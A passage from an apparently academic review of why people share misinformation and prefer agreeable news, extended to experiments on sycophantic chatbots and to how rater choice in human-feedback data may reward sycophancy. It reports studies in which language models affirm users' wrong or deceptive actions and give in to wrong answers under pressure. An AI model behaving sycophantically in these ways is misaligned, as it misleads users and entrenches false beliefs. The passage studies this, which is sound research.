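Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) had more trouble finding the effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, they repeated an experiment by Pennycook's group that used headlines about COVID-19. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. After they recruited 882 more, the combined data showed a small one.

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 of the research group's own experiments, with 26,863 participants. It included unpublished experiments, so the result does not depend on which ones a journal accepted. Accuracy prompts cut willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent, from 34.1 to 30.9 on a 100-point scale, and had no clear effect on true ones. The gap between true and false headlines widened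 by 72 per cent, but from a starting point of only about 5 points.

A 10 per cent cut is also much smaller than the reduction by half when people judged every headline. The results are compatible, because rating one headline at the start of a survey is a weak reminder. But most of the willingness to share falsehoods remained after the kind of prompt a platform could realistically use.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether prompts work on Republicans. Two teams with opposing views settled part of this dispute in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a joint analysis of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved what Republicans or conservatives shared in all 70 of their analyses, but the effect differed significantly by party in half of them, and the teams still disagree about how to interpret that difference. Researchers also do not know how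 prompts affect the people who share the most misinformation because, as *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* acknowledges, they cannot tell whether those people take part in the surveys.

### Partisan motive

In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–19 and, with permission, matched their answers to 2.7 million of their tweets. People who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news, and they favoured stories that made those opponents look bad.

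*How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, a Brookings article by three of the researchers, reports that political knowledge and scores on a test of reflective thinking were largely unrelated to sharing fake news. This counts against the idea that people share it out of ignorance. Hostility towards the other party predicted sharing news from mainstream outlets as well as fake news. The researchers think partisans look for useful material, some of which happens to be false.

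The survey is weaker evidence against inattention than against ignorance. A reflective person who knows a lot about politics can still retweet a headline without thinking, and the survey did not measure how much attention people paid when they posted. The link with hostility is also only a correlation. People who follow politics obsessively may both dislike their opponents more and see more false stories. A later preregistered study of hostility and news sharing concluded that efforts against false news should not focus on reducing partisans' dislike of each other.

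Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats did, but not necessarily because they cared less about truth. In an analysis of more than 500,000 headlines from popular news sites, centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were equally negative about both. Only the pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently more negative about Democrats. Republicans who wanted coverage that was harsher on Democrats therefore had to look beyond mainstream outlets, while Democrats could find the reverse there. The researchers warn that the pattern may reflect an unusual presidency and does not prove that the mainstream press has a liberal bias.

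If the two parties have different supplies of false news to share, counts of shared stories cannot show which party wants false news more. A chatbot that writes agreeable answers on request could supply both parties equally.

### Social reward

People may share whatever their audience will like. A team of psychologists examined this in experiments that paid people for different kinds of success. In the first, 462 Americans judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate, and half could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment raised the average number of correct answers only from 10.4 to 11.0, but it reduced partisan bias by 31 per cent. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party, where payment raised acceptance from 38 to 52 per cent.

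The second experiment, with 998 people, also paid some participants to pick out the articles that members of their party would like, before they judged whether each was accurate. Each person's score was the number of true headlines they accepted as accurate minus the number of false ones. The average was 2.02 without payment, 3.01 with payment for accuracy, 1.78 with payment for predicting the party's taste, and 2.42 with both. The fall from 2.02 to 1.78 could be chance on its own, but across all four groups the party task made people less accurate. It also made them somewhat more willing to share news that suited their party, whether true or false.

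Paying people for accurate judgements slightly improved the accuracy of the news they shared in the first experiment, but had no detectable effect in the second or in a third with 921 people. This is hard to explain if people share falsehoods mainly because they mistake them for facts.

Paying people to guess what a party likes is an artificial substitute for the approval of friends. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, took a more realistic approach, with a field study of 1,308 Twitter users and two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,637 people. In these studies, people shared more partisan news when they thought their audience agreed with them politically.

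The social reward and inattention explanations overlap because, according to Pennycook and colleagues, hoping to please followers is one of the things that distracts people from accuracy. An accuracy prompt could work by making people briefly forget their audience. The explanations differ more clearly about private choices, where the desire for approval should matter less but inattention may be just as common.

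### How far political fit outweighs truth

In the experiment with 36 headlines, truth mattered far more than politics when people judged accuracy. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *When politics trumps truth*. In 2020 they recruited Trump supporters and opponents from an online sample that matched the US census, 630 for a first round and 1,100 for a second that checked the results. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how likely each headline was to be true and how likely they were to share it with friends or family.

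The supplement by Schwalbe and colleagues reports that, in the second round, political fit raised belief in headlines by 1.17 points and truth raised it by 0.51. For sharing, the figures were 0.66 and 0.18. In a statistical model that included both factors, political fit had 2.2 times the effect of truth on belief and 3.7 times the effect on sharing. On average, people rated fake headlines that suited their side 0.65 points higher for truth than real headlines that did not. Supporters and opponents of Trump showed this bias in belief equally, and people who did well on a reasoning test were no less prone to it.

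Political fit also affected belief in real headlines more (1.27 points) than belief in fake ones (1.07). Schwalbe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people resist unwelcome truths even more strongly than they accept welcome falsehoods. The payment experiments support this interpretation, since paying people for accuracy mainly raised their belief in true headlines from the other side. However, the larger difference for real headlines could also reflect people's readiness to accept welcome truths.

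Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* lists several differences in method that may explain why truth counted for so much less here than in earlier studies. The researchers wrote their own fake headlines, such as one about Trump beating a chess grandmaster, whereas earlier studies used existing ones. They also hid the names of news outlets and told participants that the study was about memory and communication. All the political headlines were about Trump, and few Americans were neutral about him in 2020.

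The ratios of 2.2 and 3.7 are therefore specific to this set of headlines. Truth will seem to matter more if the fakes are easy to spot, and less if real events sound absurd. The set included only 24 political headlines, so the estimated effect of truth on belief is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 0.28 to 0.74 points. The finding that partisanship can outweigh truth is more reliable than any estimate of the size of the difference.

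Partisans may also doubt unwelcome headlines because of what they already know, rather than out of loyalty. Someone who has read years of unflattering stories about Trump has some grounds for doubting a flattering one. Two experiments with 1,411 Americans separated loyalty from past knowledge by assigning people identities at random, so that the groups did not differ in what they already knew. People still accepted weaker evidence for claims that suited their new identity. Loyalty can therefore bias belief by itself, though past knowledge may add to the effect among real partisans.

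When one response is true and the other false, how strongly people resist unwelcome truths matters as much as how strongly falsehoods attract them. A Republican who sees both responses about unemployment may reject the correction because it sounds like propaganda for Obama, and choose the false answer without finding it especially appealing.

### Approving of a statement known to be false

Some people know that a statement is false and approve of it anyway. Oliver Hahl and colleagues argued in 2018 that voters can see a politician who tells an obvious lie as authentic. Voters who regard the political establishment as illegitimate may take the lie as a protest against it rather than as information. Minjae Kim and colleagues describe a related habit they call partisan moral flexibility, in which supporters concede that a favoured politician got the facts wrong but defend the statement as expressing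 a deeper truth. Langdon, Effron and colleagues have written about people who excuse a false claim because they think its gist is right.

These are the clearest cases of approval without belief, and fact-checking does little about them, because the supporter already accepts the correction.

The same attitude may affect whether people call a claim true. Neuroscience News reports experiments by Boston College psychologists in which Americans considered whether a source meant to inform or deceive when deciding if a claim counted as true, even when they clearly knew the facts. Two people who agree about the unemployment figures could therefore disagree about whether a politician's statement about them was "true" because they disagree about whether the politician meant to deceive.

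Researchers can separate approval from belief by telling participants which claims are false. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, a survey experiment from 2021, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans saw misinformation headlines and were told explicitly that they were false. Some headlines suited Democrats and others Republicans, so the researchers could test whether participants favoured their own party's falsehoods despite this warning. The same design would work for chatbot responses. If raters knew which of two responses was false and still preferred it when it suited their party, mistaken belief would be an unlikely explanation.

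It is unclear how far this kind of approval extends to chatbots. Supporters excuse a politician partly because the politician is on their side, and a chatbot is not obviously on anyone's side. Someone who asks it about unemployment may just want the number, unless they are looking for support for their side of an argument.

### Few sharers, many raters

Most people share little or no false news. In the Twitter data that Brookings describes, only 3,269 of the 2.7 million tweets, about one in 800, linked to sites known for fake news. Even among the 85,344 tweets that linked to national news sites, the share was under 4 per cent. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fake News Spreads on Twitter* (2019) reports that a small number of "supersharers" accounted for most of the fake news in an earlier study.

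The sharing experiments leave out many ordinary people. Before their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues turned away 651 of the 1,672 volunteers with a Facebook or Twitter account for saying they would not consider sharing political content. This makes sense for a study of sharing, but the 51 per cent of Republicans who would have considered sharing the caravan story are therefore not typical Republicans, let alone typical raters.

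However, low rates of sharing do not show that the average person would reject an agreeable falsehood. Most people post little news of any kind, and many rarely see fake stories. Raters, by contrast, are shown the false response. Schwalbe and colleagues' census-matched sample suggests that political bias in judging headlines is common among people who may never post one.

The three explanations imply different behaviour by such a rater. If inattention is the main problem, instructions to check the facts should help, especially if they require a judgement about every response. If the main problem is social reward, ratings should be less partisan than posts, because a rater usually has no audience to please. Partisan motive would bias ratings even with such instructions and no audience, at least among raters who feel strongly about the topic. Careful judgement of each headline removed about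 half of the false sharing, and some of the rest came from honest mistakes, so the average rater probably has a modest bias towards congenial falsehoods.

An average can mislead, though, if some people supply far more ratings than others. A company that pays its raters can limit how many comparisons each one judges. But on a public site where visitors vote as often as they like, a few very active partisans could have a disproportionate influence on the data, as a few supersharers do on Twitter.

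## Wanting agreement or trusting those who agree: news and chatbots

People who choose news from their own side may enjoy hearing that they are right, or they may think their side's sources are more accurate. Both groups would buy the same newspaper, and both might prefer a chatbot response that confirms their mistaken belief. But good evidence that the agreeable source is unreliable should deter readers who want accuracy, while it might not deter those who enjoy the agreement.

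### Two explanations for choosing agreeable news

Economists have modelled both explanations for why people choose news that agrees with them. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2005 that readers value accuracy but also have a belief-confirmation motive, meaning that they like news that leans towards what they already believe. A year later, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed that readers want only accuracy but do not know which outlets provide it, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already think. Chopra, Haaland and Roth point out in *The Demand for News* (2024) that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, so figures on who reads what cannot show which one is right.

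Under the second theory, readers can strongly prefer agreeable sources even though they get no pleasure from agreement. For example, a Republican who is 80 per cent sure that unemployment rose under Obama might come across a new source. The reader thinks it is equally likely to be good, and right 90 per cent of the time, or useless, and right 50 per cent of the time.

From this reader's point of view, a good source could report that unemployment rose for two reasons. Either it did rise and the source is right (0.8 × 0.9), or it fell and the source is wrong (0.2 × 0.1). Together these give a probability of 0.74. A useless source would report a rise with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is good is then

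after a report that unemployment rose: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

after a report that it fell: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

A single report therefore raises trust in the source from 50 to 60 per cent if it agrees with the reader, and lowers it to 34 per cent if it does not. After three reports on separate claims, each of which the reader was 80 per cent sure about, trust rises to 76 per cent if all three agree with the reader and falls to 12 per cent if all three disagree.

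This reader is still open to evidence. The report that unemployment fell cuts their confidence in a rise from 80 to 63 per cent, even as it makes them doubt the source. But the same reasoning leads people who start out wrong, as this reader does, to trust a useless source more than a good one on average. A good source will contradict them nine times out of ten, leaving their average trust in it at 37 per cent, while a useless source will contradict them half the time, leaving their trust at 47 per cent. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy among such readers therefore has a reason to tell them what they expect to hear.

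The theories predict different choices when readers know how accurate each source is. Suppose the Republican learns that two sources are both right 90 per cent of the time, and that one of them usually favours Republicans. A reader who wants only accuracy has no reason to prefer either, while a reader who enjoys confirmation will still choose the one that favours Republicans.

The difference affects which fixes might work for a chatbot developer. If users reject corrections because they distrust them, a record of being right and links to official figures should help. If users simply like agreement, better evidence may make little difference to their ratings.

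### A newsletter with a known bias

Chopra and colleagues separated the two motives by showing people what a newspaper had left out. In late 2021 they surveyed Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and told them that the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office had studied a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage. The office expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which suited Democrats, and to reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs, which suited Republicans.

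The *Boston Herald* had published two articles on the subject. One gave both figures and the other gave only the job losses. The researchers told half of the respondents about the first article and half about the second, and then offered everyone a weekly newsletter of the paper's top stories on economic policy.

A second experiment reversed the bias. It used a Republican healthcare plan that the office expected to cut the deficit by more than $100 billion and increase the number of uninsured people by more than 20 million. Its one-sided article mentioned only the uninsured.

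Respondents knew both figures, so they could tell whether the paper was being selective. If they wanted only accuracy, either bias should have reduced sign-ups, but if they wanted only confirmation, a bias towards their own side should have increased them.

Neither happened. Among Trump voters, the bias against their side cut sign-ups by 5.2 percentage points, from 19.1 per cent, while the bias in their favour changed sign-ups by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Among Biden voters, the bias against their side cut sign-ups by 8.6 points, from 18.1 per cent, and the bias in their favour cut them by 2.6 points, which could also be chance.

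Respondents noticed the friendly bias. Trump voters who learned of the article that gave only the job losses rated the newsletter less accurate than other Trump voters did, but signed up about as often. If readers wanted only accuracy, they would probably have signed up less often. The similar sign-up rates suggest that the appeal of the friendly bias roughly offset the loss of accuracy. Chopra and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that wanting accuracy and wanting agreement were about equally important.

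Some of the numbers behind that estimate are imprecise. The effect of the friendly bias on Trump voters could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 4.5 points. The one-sided articles also contained no false statements, and readers who tolerate a missing statistic might still object to an invented one. The experiments are therefore better evidence of demand for convenient omissions than of demand for agreeable falsehoods.

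People did not readily admit to wanting biased news. When respondents were asked why they had or had not subscribed, those who had read about balanced coverage often mentioned accuracy. Those who had read about one-sided coverage mentioned it less and gave vaguer reasons. Chopra and colleagues think this helped them keep a good opinion of themselves. Raters who have to explain their choice between two chatbot responses might also give vague reasons when they prefer the one that agrees with them.

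In an earlier study of American Democrats, *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, the team examined how demand for news changes when it comes with a fact-checking service. They concluded that fact-checking does not necessarily reduce the tendency of people with different politics to read different news. If only doubts about accuracy kept readers on their own side, fact-checking should reduce that tendency. But it might fail because readers distrust the fact-checkers, so this result does not rule out the trust explanation.

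### Popular stories and useful arguments

A false story can attract many readers who have no taste for falsehood. Publishers decide both which of their stories are false and how exciting each one is. Suppose readers click on 11 per cent of exciting true stories and 10 per cent of exciting false ones, and on 3 per cent of dull true stories and 2 per cent of dull false ones. These readers slightly prefer true stories, whether exciting or dull. But if a publisher makes up only exciting stories and fills the rest of its site with dull true ones, readers will click on 10 per cent of its false stories and 3 per cent of its true ones. Anyone who looked only at the clicks would wrongly conclude that readers want misinformation.

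Chatbot ratings can be misleading in the same way if the agreeable responses are also friendlier than the corrections. A fair test needs to pair each agreeable response with a correction that differs from it in content and little else.

When people want to hold a particular belief, agreement alone may not satisfy them. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, notes that people cannot adopt a belief just because it would be pleasant or popular. For example, no sum of money could make you believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to support the belief, even if they look for them only because they want to believe it. When many people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying the reasons. Williams calls this a market for rationalisations, using political media as the main example, and presents the theory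 as speculative.

This would give even a partisan reader a reason to care about accuracy. An argument from an obviously biased source is less useful for convincing oneself or anyone else. Some of the concern for accuracy that Chopra and colleagues measured may therefore come from people who want a respectable source for a conclusion they have already reached.

A chatbot could also change such a market because it can produce arguments for a belief that only one user holds, while a newspaper needs many readers who want to believe the same thing before writing for them is profitable. The Republican who asks about unemployment under Obama might be happier with a list of gloomy but accurate statistics than with a bare statement that unemployment rose.

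### Users' ratings of agreeable chatbots

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts provide some of the clearest evidence that people like agreeable chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In their three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

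*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work. Some participants considered invented disputes in which the chatbot sided with them although most people thought they were in the wrong. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants rated the agreeable responses higher in quality and more trustworthy.

The trust ratings fit either theory. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that they behaved well in an argument has a reason to trust an adviser more for agreeing, just as the reader in the worked example did, so higher trust alone cannot show that people enjoyed the flattery.

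Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to separating the motives by asking people why they liked a chatbot. They had 500 participants talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

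These answers suggest a motive other than the belief that agreeable advice is more accurate. But a tactful chatbot could make users feel understood without confirming their errors. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the less agreeable chatbots.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political issues and four language models. Participants discussed issues such as gun control and abortion with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), they also rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again.

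Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a similar comparison but included two degrees of sycophancy. They assigned 200 people to one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be more agreeable than usual. Each person discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two extra-agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one on any measure.

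In separate tests, the researchers had a simulated user keep pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. The people in the experiment therefore gave the lowest marks to the version that best resisted error. But their conversations were about policy, not the test questions, so they did not knowingly prefer false answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both its tone and how much it agreed, so they cannot tell which change people disliked.

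### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

People can also show a preference for a chatbot before reading any of its answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose between two chatbots that would check political headlines for them. The researchers listed some of the outlets each chatbot would use, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not call either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2 per cent chose the right-leaning one.

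Moderates complicate the picture, because 75.4 per cent of them also chose the left-leaning chatbot. Many people in the middle apparently thought its sources were better, and some of the liberals who chose it may have had the same reason. If moderates are a fair guide to what people would choose without a political stake, then politics moved liberals by about 13 points and conservatives by about 40. Even so, more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot. (It was in fact slightly more accurate, though participants could not have known that when they chose.)

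The same study shows that people can choose a friendly source and still listen to an unfriendly one. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave 412 people both chatbots in turn. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after discussing it with the chatbot. When a chatbot correctly called a false headline false, trust in it fell by 0.78 points on average. The fall was no smaller when people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. For true headlines, the chatbot's politics made a small difference, mainly when the headline was also politically distant from the reader.

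This is encouraging for corrections, because a Republican who would never have picked the left-leaning chatbot might still accept what it says about unemployment, especially if it shows its sources, as both of these chatbots did. But He and colleagues measured trust in headlines and did not ask people which answers they liked, and someone can accept a correction and still give it a low rating.

Incorrect chatbot answers also changed people's minds. In the experiment where people used both chatbots, trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false.

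### Evidence against a demand for more agreement

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran a much broader test in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or how much tax someone owes. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

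Besides slightly reducing usefulness and demand for reuse, extra sycophancy lowered enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The choices about reuse had real consequences, since the researchers carried them out for a random 1 per cent of participants. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the difference that extra sycophancy made. On these tasks, people seem to have cared more about competent help than about flattery.

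Another team asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgments. Participants, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, participants saw less slant and, on average, said they were more interested in using the model in the future.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured how much approval a balanced answer loses among people who would rather hear their own side. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration, then showed them answers without saying which model wrote them or how the researchers prompted it. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave a paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people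 disagree. The table shows average approval across 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the unweighted average of the two sides.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Argues whichever side the reader is on | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

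A balanced answer does best if everyone has to get the same one, which fits the finding that neutral answers made people more interested in a model on average. But a chatbot that knew each user's position could do even better by taking each user's side, so an average preference for neutral answers doesn't rule out a reward for political tailoring.

The reward is fairly small, at about 0.06 points. Readers rated balanced answers and answers that took their side as almost equally fair. On some issues, though, giving both sides lowered approval much more, by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the other side was simply wrong.

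Participants in this study also rated one answer at a time. A small difference in average approval could still become a consistent preference if raters compared a balanced answer directly with one that took their side. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, so their results provide little evidence about whether people would approve of false statements of fact.

### How the results fit together

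Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons. Naveed and Fain found that people liked a chatbot less when it agreed less than usual, but did not like it more when it agreed more than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only increased agreement, and found that people slightly disliked it. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral and a challenging one, which is closer to testing reduced agreement. People can therefore prefer a chatbot labeled "sycophantic" to a critical one without preferring it to an ordinary one.

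One explanation is that approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that point, and they found that 54 other models were also sycophantic in their tests. This is plausible, but no single experiment has traced the whole curve. Doing so would require testing a series of chatbots that differed only in how much they agreed, from very critical to fawning, on the same people and topics. The best level of agreement might also differ greatly between users and between subjects.

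If the explanation is right, the finding that people do not want more sycophancy is only partly reassuring. A company would have no commercial reason to make its chatbot more flattering, but could lose approval by making it less flattering. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version already gave in to a wrong answer much more often than the objective one.

The subject of the conversation matters too. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot has only the user's account and few facts to contradict it, and the user may mainly want comfort. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants for good decisions, so empty agreement could cost them money. They concede that sycophancy might have stronger effects when the subject is tied to people's identity or self-image. Political questions often are, and people are rarely paid for getting them right. Users who ask about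 unemployment under Obama may therefore behave more like those who describe a quarrel, although they can check the answer, which people in a quarrel usually cannot.

Studies also differ in when users judge the chatbot. A rating given straight after a conversation may reflect how pleasant it was, whereas a decision to use the chatbot again should depend more on whether it helped. Conlon and Schwardmann collected both measures within a few minutes, and extra sycophancy lowered both. Over months, people might learn that an agreeable chatbot had misled them, but on most political questions they would never find out.

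### Do agreeable chatbots harden views?

Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot can both be popular and change people's minds. According to Iyer, talking to the validating chatbot made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot with no special instructions did not make them significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would.

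Their third experiment separated the facts a chatbot offered from its praise. When both chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging one. When neither offered facts, there was no such difference. Enjoyment, however, came from the validation, as PsyPost reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*. This supports Williams's idea that people need reasons and not just encouragement to hold a belief more strongly. It also means that a chatbot could make someone's views more extreme by selecting true statements that support them, much like the newspaper that left out one of the two statistics.

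Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice had the opposite effect. Without a chatbot, people who initially leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that distance by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, only 10 per cent expected the chatbot to bring people at least that much closer together, and 82.3 per cent expected it to push them further apart.

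The ordinary chatbot had this effect even though 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The other 38 per cent may have mattered more, because users were less likely to have thought of them already. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77 per cent and the effect almost disappeared, leaving people about as far apart as if they had decided alone. Sycophancy did push people apart, but in these tasks it never outweighed the useful information that came with it.

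Batista and Griffiths describe a situation where the useful information is missing. Their 557 participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but someone might easily guess that the numbers go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12 because it fits that guess, the example is not evidence for the guess, even though it seems to be. The chatbot would have offered a similar example whether or not the guess was right.

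Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who thinks the examples are a fair sample. On average, such people give each possible rule the same probability as before they consulted the chatbot, but each person becomes increasingly confident in their own guess. As in the worked example about trust, this can happen even if the person has no wish to be right.

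In the experiment, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule when they saw random sequences of even numbers. Only 5.9 per cent found it with an ordinary chatbot, similar to the 8.4 per cent who did with one told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as openly sycophantic ones did. A number puzzle is very different from politics, but a user who asks for signs that the economy did badly under Obama and treats the list as a fair sample would be making the same mistake.

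Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no clear difference between the four versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary version. If people dislike becoming less sure, that might help explain the objective version's low ratings, though the study did not test this.

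### What users notice

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complain that sycophancy researchers rarely ask users what they perceive. Sycophancy implies trying to win someone's approval, but none of the measures they reviewed tested whether people saw the responses that way. Most relied on fixed prompts or used another language model as the judge. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have measured only the text.

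The experiments with real users partly answer this complaint, and they suggest that users' perceptions can differ a lot from what researchers intend. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), each participant talked to a chatbot that spoke for a political party and was set up to agree or disagree with the participant. When asked afterwards whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed, 26.6 per cent gave the answer that the researchers had not intended, and in one of the four groups 46.4 per cent did. A partisan label or a polite tone may affect users as much as the argument itself.

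Knowing about the problem may not help much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named sycophancy as a major concern about AI responded to the ordinary chatbot's advice much as everyone else did.

Users may see agreement as a sign of fairness. Batista and Griffiths note that participants in the research on personal conflicts rated the sycophantic models as less biased. If raters make the same mistake with political answers, a developer who asks them to rate biased answers lower could end up rewarding answers that agree with them.

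## What human feedback data reward

Experiments with chatbot users show what people like when a researcher asks them. Those preferences can shape a language model only if they also appear in the comparisons that developers collect, and the people who make those comparisons are often not the ones who asked the questions.

### Two ways a false answer can win

A rater might have either of two reasons for picking the response that says unemployment rose under Obama. The rater may share the belief and so think the false response is accurate, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Or the rater may not share it but still prefer the response that suits the person who asked, because it seems kinder or spares them embarrassment.

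When a Republican rates responses to their own question, agreement with their own belief and the hurt of being corrected both favour the response that confirms the belief, so the choice cannot show which one mattered. A paid Republican rater may share the belief, but a correction addressed to someone else hurts less. A paid Democrat probably believes the opposite, so agreement with their own belief favours the correction. If this rater still picks the confirmation, a wish to support the asker is a more likely explanation.

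The choice of rater affects the data, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 40 per cent of raters would choose the answer confirming the asker's belief if neither party membership nor a wish to support the asker influenced them, perhaps because that answer is shorter. Belonging to the asker's party raises this figure by 15 points, belonging to the other party lowers it by 15, and the wish to support the asker raises it by 5 whoever is rating.

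| Who rates the Republican's question | Effect of own belief | Effect of supporting the asker | Share choosing the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | +15 | +5 | 60% |
| A Republican stranger | +15 | +5 | 60% |
| A Democratic stranger | −15 | +5 | 30% |
| Strangers, half from each party | 0 | +5 | 45% |

In the mixed pool, the effects of the raters' own beliefs cancel out, and the correction wins most comparisons. This does not happen when users rate answers to their own questions, because a Democrat who asks about Reagan would choose the answer that confirms their belief 60 per cent of the time.

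A politically unbalanced pool of independent raters would teach the reward model to favour one party's claims, which is ordinary political bias and not sycophancy. If most raters were Democrats, for example, they would tend to reject the Republican's error about Obama and accept the Democrat's error about Reagan. Independent raters also don't help much with errors that people of all parties share, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

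### When the author of the question is also the judge

Shapira and colleagues call labelling "author-coupled" when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than labelling by independent raters. The conjecture depends on much of the bias coming from raters who prefer responses that match their own views. If raters favour agreement mainly to support the asker, separating the two roles would make less difference.

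Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, and nobody else seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would be simple to design. Users would write questions that contain their own misconceptions, and then both they and a group of strangers would judge the same pairs of responses.

Comparing existing datasets is a poor way to test whether writing the prompt affects how much raters reward agreement. In PRISM, a collection of conversations from late 2023, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Community Alignment, a newer dataset, includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the replies, so at least nine of them were judging replies to someone else's prompt (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The projects also used different models, recruited different people and asked for different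 judgements. PRISM's participants placed each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", while Community Alignment's chose the best of four. Any of these differences could affect how much the raters rewarded agreement.

### Early measurements

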